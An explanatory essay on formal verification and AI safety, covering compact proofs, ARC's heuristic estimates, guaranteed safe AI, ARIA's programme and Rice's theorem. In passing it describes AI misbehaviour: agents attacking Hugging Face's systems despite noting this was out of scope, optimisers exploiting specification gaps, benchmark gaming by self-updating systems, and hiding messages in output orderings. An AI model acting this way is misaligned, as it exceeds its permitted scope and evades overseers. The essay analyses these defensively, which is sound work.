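| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat small numbers alike, with careful error bounds | 2 million | 70.2% |
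| The same, without one technique for combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify one part of the model, with crude error bounds | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by 25 points. The last bound is true but useless, since random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

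The bounds weaken because a proof must cover the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained. Suppose a simplification leaves a hundred small errors of 0.01 each. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1. Without information about how they are related, a proof must allow for all of them having the same sign, for a total of 1. In a network, such errors also pass through several multiplications, so the worst case grows quickly. When the team simplified several of the model's tables of weights separately, the proved limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. The team suspects that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, compact proofs will remain loose for large networks, however well people understand the main algorithm.

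Gross and colleagues found that the bound was tighter in models whose weights matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to grade explanations of networks, which is useful even when the bound is loose.

If the method did scale, it could prove a minimum for a model's average score over a stated range of inputs, provided a program can compute the score. A guaranteed average of 95% would not prove that a particular failure never happens, and the worst failures may be in the other 5% of cases. Testing every input is also infeasible for language, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word parts allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of length 1,000.

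### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that one might settle for an argument about typical errors instead of one about the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their work, has pursued this idea for several years and describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

ARC's work on this began with the problem of getting a model to report honestly what it has internally registered. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict normal footage even though it has internally registered the tampering. ARC has since turned to the more mathematical question of how well one can estimate a network's behaviour by analysing its weights.

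A heuristic argument, in ARC's sense, estimates a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. The network with two hidden units shows how this works. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the question is the average value of y:

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/6.
2. Pretend that it follows the bell curve with that average and variance. Then h₁ is 0.163 on average, and so is h₂.
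3. The estimate for y is therefore 0.326.

The true average is 1/3, so the estimate of 0.326 is about 2% too low. Getting an error that small by sampling would typically take about a thousand runs of the network on random inputs. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the true value is close to 0.326, and a better argument may replace this estimate.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) did this at a larger scale. An MLP is a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The ones in this paper had random weights and no training. The method passes a description of the values through the network layer by layer. The description starts with averages and variances, then adds finer statistics that measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

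They compared the method with sampling on networks with 256 units per layer, allowing both the same amount of arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did, and with four it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also proved that, at any fixed depth, the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough and the required error is small enough.

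The results on rare events matter most for safety. Sampling gives little information about an event that never appears in the sample. The new method estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take.

ARC's larger hope is what it calls the matching sampling principle. Wu and colleagues conjecture that analysing a network can always do at least as well as sampling it, given knowledge of how training produced the weights. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the principle has led to many concrete technical problems. ARC has also launched a public contest for better estimates on random networks.

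A summary of ARC's 2025 post on the principle, *competing with sampling*, gives an example of what the approach could do. Suppose a catastrophe requires three unrelated conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to estimate the chance that all three occur together. Someone who understands that the conditions are unrelated can estimate each chance with about three million samples and multiply the results.

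The main danger is that the conditions may be linked. If two of the three in this example always occur together, the true chance is one in 10¹², a million times higher than the estimate. Random weights rarely contain such links, but training can create them, and so could a person trying to hide a dangerous behaviour in a model. Wu and colleagues' theorem concerns the average error over random weights, so it gives no assurance about a trained network. They expect that estimates for trained or deliberately rigged networks will need a record of how the weights were produced.

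They would also like to train models on these estimates. Ordinary training corrects a model only for mistakes it makes on its training examples, but a model trained on an estimate could learn to avoid a rare disaster that has never happened. So far they have used this method only to train a small network to imitate a random one with 16 units per layer, and it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

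If the approach worked for language models, it could support a claim such as "this model erases its logs in fewer than one conversation in a billion". That number would not be proved, but sampling could hardly provide it. Estimating it would require a mathematical description of the conversations people have with the model, but Wu and colleagues' method needs inputs that follow a known formula. The event must also be one that a program can recognise, such as erasing a log. Estimating the chance of harm outside the computer would require a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

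## Can an AI system be proved safe relative to a model of the world?

With a world model, a theorem can cover the consequences of an AI system's actions as well as its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing AI safety on such theorems. The paper, whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence that a powerful system is safe. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

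They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier supplies evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

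The definition also requires the specification to encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can really happen.

Formally, a policy π chooses an action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. For example, ψ could be the probability that a self-driving car hits somebody within a year, and the permitted range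 could be below one in a million.

The model returns a set of distributions because nobody can put a reliable probability on some events, such as what a particular pedestrian will do. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set.

### Checking the plan instead of the network

Proving an AI system safe relative to a model of the world does not require a proof about the weights of a neural network. Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam, and the water must never rise above 10 metres. In the model, rivers add between 0 and 0.3 metres an hour, and the gates can release up to 0.5 metres an hour.

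1. A neural network studies the weather and electricity prices, and proposes to release a metres in the next hour.
2. The verifier, a few lines of code, computes the highest level the water could reach: x + 0.3 − a, where x is the present level.
3. If the answer is at most 10, the gates carry out the proposal.
4. Otherwise the verifier refuses it, and a simple backup rule releases 0.3 metres.

At 9.9 metres, for example, the verifier rejects a release of 0.1 metres, because the water could reach 10.1. If the level starts at or below 10 metres, it never rises above 10, because neither an approved release nor the backup can raise it past that limit. Like Hoare's division example, the proof uses a loop invariant, and it holds for any network.

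Checking proposals can be much easier than understanding the system that produces them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. But refusing a proposal is safe only if there is a safe alternative. A car at full speed cannot just switch off its controller, so it also needs a trustworthy backup that can stop it.

When chance plays a part, the verifier needs a different kind of argument. Suppose a drone hovers 20 metres from a wall. Each second it moves one metre nearer with probability 1/3 and one metre farther away with probability 2/3. Give the drone a score of 2⁻ᵏ when it is k metres from the wall, so that a drone at the wall scores 1:

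1. A move towards the wall doubles the score, and a move away halves it.
2. The average score after a move is therefore 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1 times the old one, so it does not change.
3. The average stays at 2⁻²⁰, its starting value, however long the flight lasts.
4. The chance of ever hitting the wall therefore cannot exceed 2⁻²⁰, or just under one in a million. Otherwise the average score would be higher.

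Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale if its average never rises. An AI system can search for a suitable score, and a small program can check it. If a neural network steers the drone, the verifier can block any move that would raise the average.

### Weak and strong versions

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
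| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A trained generator of causal models, which people test against scientists' models | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Random tests built from templates |
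| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts | Fuzzing |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | Fuzzing guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
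| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. The proof about the dam reaches level 9 and is short enough for level 10, but its specification reaches only level 3. A strong verifier cannot make up for a weak model. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator would be rigorous, but the simulator is a black box that might represent the world incorrectly.

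One system can combine several levels. For example, its designers might prove that a sensor works in every possible world, but use a much rougher model of the people around the system.

### From the model to the world

Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most ε, and let c be the probability that the model covers what really happens. Harm can then come about in two ways:

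1. The model covers what happens, and harm occurs anyway. The probability of this is at most ε.
2. Something happens that the model does not cover. The probability of this is 1 − c, and because the proof doesn't apply, we have to assume the worst.

The real limit is therefore ε + (1 − c). If ε is one in a million and c is 0.95, the limit is 0.050001, or about 5%. Reducing ε to one in a billion would still leave it at about 5%. With ε at one in a million, c would have to be 0.999999 to bring the limit down to two in a million.

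Nobody can prove the value of c, so it has to be estimated from evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing this test, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million miles. Testing a world model to the same standard takes a similar effort, and the results apply only if conditions stay the same.

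Small errors also add up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most d in each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − d)ⁿ. For the dam, an hourly error rate of one in 100,000 means the guarantee holds for a year with probability at least about 92%.

The designers can raise c by making the model allow for a wider range of conditions, but this makes the system less useful. Suppose the rivers bring more than 0.3 metres an hour in 5% of years, and more than 0.5 metres in 0.1% of years. Raising the model's limit from 0.3 to 0.5 then raises c from 0.95 to 0.999. But when the water is at 9.7 metres, the operator can no longer hold it all back, and has to release at least 0.2 metres an hour even in dry weather.

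If the limit is 0.6, the level can rise by 0.1 metres an hour even with the gates fully open. If storms last up to 20 hours, the operator has to keep the reservoir at 8 metres or below, which leaves a fifth of its depth unused. Similarly, if a self-driving car's model allows for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, the car will drive very slowly through any busy street.

The AI system itself can also lower c. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one plan in 10,000 because of an error in the model. A system that proposes plans at random will rarely propose one of these, but a system that searches a million plans for the most profitable one will find about a hundred. If the error makes harmful plans look profitable, the system will pick one of them. This can happen even if the system doesn't intend to deceive.

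Monitoring gives some protection. If the dam's sensors measure an inflow of 0.4 metres an hour when the model allows at most 0.3, the backup can take over and fully open the gates before the water reaches the top. But the theorem would still hold if the releases flooded a village downstream, because neither the model nor the specification includes the village. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the model to cover all relevant effects, but a proof checker cannot verify that it does.

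### Provably safe systems

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made a stronger proposal in *Provably safe systems*, calling it the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). Programs would carry machine-checkable proofs that they meet their specifications, and chips would not run any program without one. Secure hardware would also check the actions of drones, robots and factories before they happened.

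Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems in this scheme would not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Instead, networks would discover algorithms and help write programs and proofs, and people would deploy the programs. In the broader scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, a network can stay in use as long as a verifier checks what it proposes.

Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Provable safety checks would stop the attack at every stage. The design software would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

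How hard it would be to build the DNA machine depends on what it has to prove:

| Before it makes any DNA, the machine needs a proof that | What the proof requires |
| --- | --- |
| the DNA is harmless to people | A model of human biology |
| the DNA does not belong to certain known pathogens | A definition of those pathogens |
| an authority has approved the sequence | Digital signatures and tamper-resistant hardware |

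Engineers could plausibly meet the last requirement, at least for the software, with methods like those used to verify seL4 and Signal. The proof would guarantee only that the machine obeys the authority, and people would still have to judge which sequences are dangerous.

### Objections and replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of both proposals, and Omohundro replied. Dickson argued generally that a proof applies to symbols and not to physical things. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

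Omohundro replied that people safely cross millions of bridges every day because engineers have reliable models and design rules. If someone wrote those rules in Lean, anyone could check that a new bridge follows them without trusting its designer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Another participant objected that design rules work because designers want their bridges to stand, and that a hostile designer could follow the rules and still build a bridge that falls. This is a serious problem for Omohundro's argument, because the proposal is meant to withstand hostile AI systems.

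#### Incomplete biology

Dickson argued that nobody can model the effects of an arbitrary DNA sequence. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can affect it for years. Hatfield-Dodds made the same objection in his 2024 talk, saying that the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

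Omohundro agreed that we cannot yet tell which sequences are safe, and said the machine should therefore make only approved ones. A regulator would sign each permitted sequence, and the hardware would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. This answers the objection by choosing the easiest specification in the table. The machine would be useful, but far less ambitious than the 2023 wording suggests.

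#### Missing data

Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. Dickson's example was a project in which scientists, including a team at Google, mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data and allow generously for uncertainty, but Dickson thought the problem deserved more than a footnote.

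When another commenter argued that complex systems are impossible to predict, Omohundro replied that a proof need not simulate a system step by step. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring keeps its total energy E, so its distance from its rest position can never exceed √(2E/k), where k is the stiffness of the spring. If k is 100 newtons per metre and E is at most 2 joules, the weight stays within 20 centimetres of that position. A rough limit on the starting energy is enough to prove this, wherever the weight started. Engineers can look for such shortcuts when they design a machine, but nobody has found one for the effect of a virus on a person.

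#### Moving the problem

Hatfield-Dodds objected that the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers list the dangers directly and ask why each would or wouldn't arise.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this. They argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly, so a regulator can challenge them. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself need accurate knowledge of the world, so accurate models must be possible. The first argument is good, but the second is weaker, because a system can know enough to carry out one harmful plan without having a model that covers the side effects of every plan. Its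 knowledge might also be stored in weights that nobody can interpret.

#### Help from AI

Omohundro expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and hoped that they would then help with formal models too. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with models or data. The forecast about proofs has come true, as the agents' work on xv6 shows. That success is little evidence that AI can model the effects of a new virus, because a proof checker can reject a wrong proof immediately, but finding the errors in a model of biology requires observation.

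#### The machine in front of you

Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in the laboratory, since its wiring might have a fault or a hidden back door. Omohundro proposed tamper-detecting hardware and a verifiable record of each part from manufacture onwards. These measures would make fraud harder, but the buyer would still have to trust whoever first inspected the parts.

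Hatfield-Dodds bet a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* $10,000 against $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have produced a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked, and built at least three copies. If somebody does, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. The bet is a small test of whether proofs can cover physical objects. A lock has few parts and involves no biology, so failure would count against the more ambitious proposals.

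### Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British agency that also funds the Keystone inference server. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. It began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027.

The original plan had three parts. First, mathematicians would develop a language for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on this theory, including one at the University of Birmingham on supermartingales like the drone's score. Second, a non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to train AI systems to use these tools. Third, other teams would test the result in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. In April 2025 ARIA chose nine teams for the third part, two of them with leaders from Oxford, according to the University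 of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million project, because ordinary AI models were improving so fast that it expected them to gain the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He proposed a new demonstration, a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

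The programme later cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications and moved the money towards cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI solely through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that approves each output, but developers had already made high-risk AI openly available. *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 programme thesis by Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple remains as an adviser.

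The programme now has eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The nine original teams can finish their first phase, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few of them.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, as of December 2026, describes one of the physical projects in detail. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and picked out the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test them. The page reports no verified controller at work in an energy network, a clinical trial or a telecommunications network. ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress, not any failure of the world models. The cancellation is therefore not evidence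 that such models are impossible, but the programme will now produce less evidence that they work.

### Where good enough models exist

Software has the best models, because people wrote the rules that the models have to describe. Those models can still be wrong, as the bug in the official description of RISC-V processors showed, but researchers can test them against real chips millions of times.

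Machines in controlled surroundings come next. Engineers already build models by hand for aircraft controllers. Researchers have formally verified part of ACAS X, a system that tells aircraft how to avoid collisions, assuming the planes respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. The dam also belongs in this group, since its physics is simple and its sensors show when an assumption fails.

Energy grids and supply chains have a known structure but depend on weather and people's decisions. A guarantee can still be useful if it states a condition that someone can monitor. For example, a verifier could prove that a delivery plan never leaves a hospital without a drug as long as demand stays below 120% of the forecast. If demand reaches that level, the hospital knows the guarantee no longer holds.

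Engineers can model a self-driving car well but have poor models of the people around it. Dickson noted in 2024 that no self-driving car came with a proof that it would not crash. Engineers can prove narrower claims, such as that the car always keeps enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as the model allows.

Models of epidemics, the climate and the economy exist, but their causal structure is uncertain. Dalrymple and colleagues included an AI system that stabilises the climate among their more ambitious examples. Ammann is more cautious and does not aim for certified autonomous systems in such fields. The thesis proposes that verification there might check a model's consistency instead of its correctness.

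Nobody has a world model good enough to prove that a general-purpose chatbot never gives harmful advice. Such a model would have to predict what each user does with an answer and how other people respond. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful. Proving that would require a less detailed model of the world, but the verifier would have to extract the chatbot's beliefs from its network.

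## Is alignment harder to prove than software security?

Alignment is much harder to prove than software security, mainly because of what the proof would have to cover. The case rests on four premises:

1. People can write down what security requires of a program, but not what alignment requires of an AI system.
2. Programmers design programs and can redesign them to make a proof easier, while a network's weights come out of training.
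3. A program has a definite boundary, while the effects of an agent's actions spread through the world.
4. A capable system searches for whatever scores best, so it tends to find the gap between a specification and what people meant by it.

Each premise has exceptions, and some premises weaken when proofs take little effort to produce. Some writers also argue that alignment is unprovable in principle, citing theorems in logic that apply equally to ordinary software. Those theorems therefore can't explain why alignment would be harder to prove than software security.

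### Can anyone write the requirement down?

Formal verification needs a specification that a computer can work with. Some requirements have one. Others have only a philosophical statement, or a mathematical one that no computer could evaluate. For the rest, nobody has found a satisfactory statement at all. Security and alignment have requirements of every kind:

| State of the requirement | Example from security | Example from alignment |
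| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal and usable by a computer | A program never writes outside its own memory | An agent never changes the test files |
| Stated, but beyond any computer | A chip leaks nothing through any physical effect | A system does what its user would want after considering every consequence |
| Not satisfactorily stated | Staff tell callers no more than they should | A system respects human values |

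A larger share of software security than of alignment belongs in the top row. Memory safety, secrecy and many access rules belong there. A proof that only the account holder can authorise a payment stops any thief who tries to bypass the customer, though it doesn't help a customer whom a fraudster has talked into authorising one. Alignment concerns everything a system might do for somebody, and most of that belongs in the lower rows.

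*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) divides the difficulty into three parts: deciding what the system should be aligned with, finding out what people want, and keeping up when their wishes change. Even narrow tasks require such decisions. When researchers removed stereotypes from a computer's representation of words, they deleted the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". That seems sensible, but someone had to judge which associations were harmful. An AI system can also change the standard people judge it by. If daily contact with AI agents makes people more willing to let agents act on their own, behaviour that once counted as misaligned may become acceptable.

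This argument is strongest against aligning AI with "human values". One user's intention for one task can be quite definite, and Großmann grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Other researchers propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but points out that someone then has to define a fair process.

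Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that nobody has to specify alignment as a whole. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that each application can have its own specification of the situations the system must avoid, and that developers can cover a wide range of work by producing many such applications. The essay also proposes using AI to find gaps in the specifications. For the dam, an assistant could search for plans that keep the water below 10 metres and show the engineers the most surprising ones. If one of these released a great deal of water at once, they might notice that the specification doesn't protect the village downstream. This could catch many omissions, provided the engineers recognise a bad plan.

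*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) likewise has the verifier check the answer and a person check the question. When proofs are easy to produce, it is practical to try many specifications and see what follows from each. In ordinary software, a theorem about the whole program also exposes mistakes in the specifications of its parts, as with the sorting function inside the lookup program. But the alignment specification is the outermost one, so no larger theorem can expose its mistakes.

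### Designed programs and trained networks

The seL4 team banned awkward features of C and kept interrupts mostly off to make the proof manageable. Developers have much less control over a network's weights. But agents have verified xv6, a kernel that wasn't designed for proof, so redesigning programs matters less than it used to. Programs still have an advantage over networks because their parts have a purpose, which a prover can use.

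The best objection to this premise is that the proof need not be about the weights. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that resembles the dam's verifier and works for any network that always finishes. A program called the judge checks each output, and the filter replaces any rejected output with a fixed reply, such as a refusal. The whole difficulty is then in writing the judge, and nobody knows how to write one for honesty or good advice.

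The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. Two actions can each look harmless but do damage together, so the judge has to evaluate the whole history. Melo and colleagues add that an agent running in a loop might never finish, and they suggest forcing it to stop after a set number of steps.

Another reply is to replace parts of the network with verified code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that learned to add binary numbers. An automated tool analyzed the trained network and produced a Python program that did the same thing. The researchers translated the program into Dafny and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark also expects that most of a large language model's weights store facts, so researchers could separate the facts from a much smaller set of algorithms and prove properties of the algorithms.

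Addition is an easy case because its specification is well known. Spotting tumours has no such specification, so engineers could prove only general properties of an extracted program, such as that it never crashes. They would also need to check the program's stored facts against the world.

Direct proofs about networks look even less promising. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls the compact proofs about tiny transformers approximately a negative result, because the computation they required still grew almost with the cube of the model's width. Doubling the width therefore makes a proof take nearly eight times as much computation. Better proof search makes extracted code easier to verify, but it doesn't help when every proof is enormously long.

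### Effects beyond the boundary

A proof that a program resists attack holds no matter how clever the attacker is, because in the proof's model the attacker can only choose inputs.

Proving that a program doesn't harm anything else is much harder. Suppose an agent sends only well-formed requests to other companies' servers, and one request triggers an unknown bug. Proving that this never happens would require an accurate description of every server the agent might contact, including its bugs.

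Some harms depend on facts that don't exist yet. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless today, but a new pathogen might later rely on a similar interaction, and the same help would then be dangerous.

Guarantees about single agents don't guarantee that a group of them is safe, either. If a thousand investors each tell an agent to sell when prices fall by 5%, every agent does what its owner intended, but together they can cause a crash. Software has a milder version of this problem, as with the two access rules that together exposed a model's weights, but a company can at least write down all its rules and check the combinations.

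A program's boundaries are not perfectly definite. Spectre and Rowhammer attacks can bypass proven security guarantees because real chips do things that the models left out. Engineers can add a known hardware leak to the model and redo the proof, but modeling how people will react to an agent's messages is a different kind of task.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a cautious model can be enough. In place of the whole-body simulation that Dickson thought necessary in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the reply proposes a much smaller calculation:

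1. List the proteins that the virus's genes encode.
2. List the proteins on the surface of human cells.
3. For each pair, model a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, and check whether the viral protein could help the virus to enter the cell.
4. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect a human.

The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson points out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA, and a bacterium can produce a toxin without entering any cell. Still, the example shows that proving safety can be far easier than making a prediction. The essay concedes that present methods can't yet carry out its larger plan for biological defence.

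The essay also suggests limiting how much an AI system can communicate. If the verifier requires proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer is, the system can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Sorting a list of different numbers meets this condition. Sorting people by age may not, because ten people of the same age can appear in 3,628,800 orders, which leaves room for a hidden message of about 21 bits. A specification that fixes the order of ties prevents this.

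A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet such a condition. The fraction is probably small, since a letter, a building design or a treatment plan usually has many acceptable versions. The commenter also asked how anyone could produce a cautious model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. The essay says that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots and that it does not try to control an advanced system's goals.

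Proofs that are easy to produce help with this premise indirectly. A stray request cannot break a verified server, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. With enough verified software, an agent could do much less damage by exploiting bugs, though it could still do damage by persuading people.

### An optimiser and the gap

Training is a search for whatever earns the highest score, and a capable agent also searches among plans. Either search can find loopholes in a specification, whereas an ordinary program doesn't look for them. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models against a learned stand-in for human judgement. As the optimisation became stronger, true performance first rose and then fell.

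Scores can mislead even without a clever opponent. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a system that replaces itself with an updated version whenever a benchmark score goes up. The benchmark has a time limit. Suppose it consists of ten tasks, and the original system does all ten correctly but too slowly to score. Each update makes one task fast and gets another wrong:

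| Version | Right within the time limit (the benchmark score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | Right in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The benchmark score rises with every update, while the number of correct answers falls from ten to five. Each update could come with a valid proof that it raises the score, but the number of correct answers would still fall. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost answers.

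On the other hand, a proof is one of the few safeguards that does not weaken as the search becomes stronger, because an optimiser can exploit only what the theorem leaves out. Stronger search therefore adds little difficulty by itself, but it makes every omission in the specification or the world model more dangerous. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* expects specifications to work for well-defined programs and to fail for human values "under arbitrary optimization pressure".

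Großmann quotes an investigation into a recent attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face's systems. One agent correctly noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible otherwise and other agents were doing the same. A simple prohibition, enforced by a verified sandbox that allowed connections only to listed addresses, could have blocked the attack without any definition of intention, provided Hugging Face's systems were not on the list.

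Proof search that takes little compute can weaken or strengthen an alignment guarantee. An agent that writes both the specification and the proof can choose a weak specification. Developers can also have a second system look for the most harmful plan the specification allows, then fix the specification before deploying anything.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice published a theorem about every property that concerns what programs do and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can take an arbitrary program, always finish, and always determine correctly whether the program has the property. The property "never deletes the tests" shows why:

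1. Suppose a checker V always finishes and is always right.
2. Write a program D that runs V on D's own code. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain its own code.
3. If V reports "safe", D deletes the tests. If V reports "unsafe", D stops without doing anything.
4. V is wrong about D in both cases, so no such checker exists.

Moser and colleagues use the same construction to show that no automatic gate can accept all genuine improvements to an AI system and nothing else. Hiding the gate's code makes D harder for an attacker to find but doesn't eliminate it.

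The theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but not a proof about a program that somebody has chosen or designed. No general test for memory safety exists either, yet people have proved that seL4 is memory-safe. They could do this because a proof assistant doesn't have to settle every case. It accepts a program when somebody supplies a valid proof and otherwise gives no verdict. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* adds that the difficult cases are rare in real code. For example, someone could write a program that crashes only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an unproven claim about sums of prime numbers, but no reviewer would approve it.

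Melo and colleagues rightly conclude that, in practice, we should build systems from parts with proved properties instead of testing arbitrary systems afterwards. The drawback, as Moser and colleagues point out, is that a gate that requires a proof never accepts a bad update but must miss infinitely many good ones. An update may be an improvement only because the old version would have run forever, which can't always be proved. Missed improvements slow progress but don't make the system unsafe.

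*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) allows that someone might verify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. It bases this on a theorem that no algorithm can predict, for every self-modifying system, whether its safety will survive the next change.

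The dam is a counterexample to the broader reading. Its verifier checks each proposal, so the proof holds even if the operators replace the network every day, as long as they don't change the verifier. Gumbau Mezquita considers such shields a sacrifice of generality because the system can no longer rewrite every part of itself, but most developers would gladly accept that limit.

The question is decidable for a single network. Melo and colleagues note that a network with an input of L bits has only 2ᴸ possible inputs, so a computer could in principle try them all, but this would take too long when L is large.

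### Löb's theorem and trusted successors

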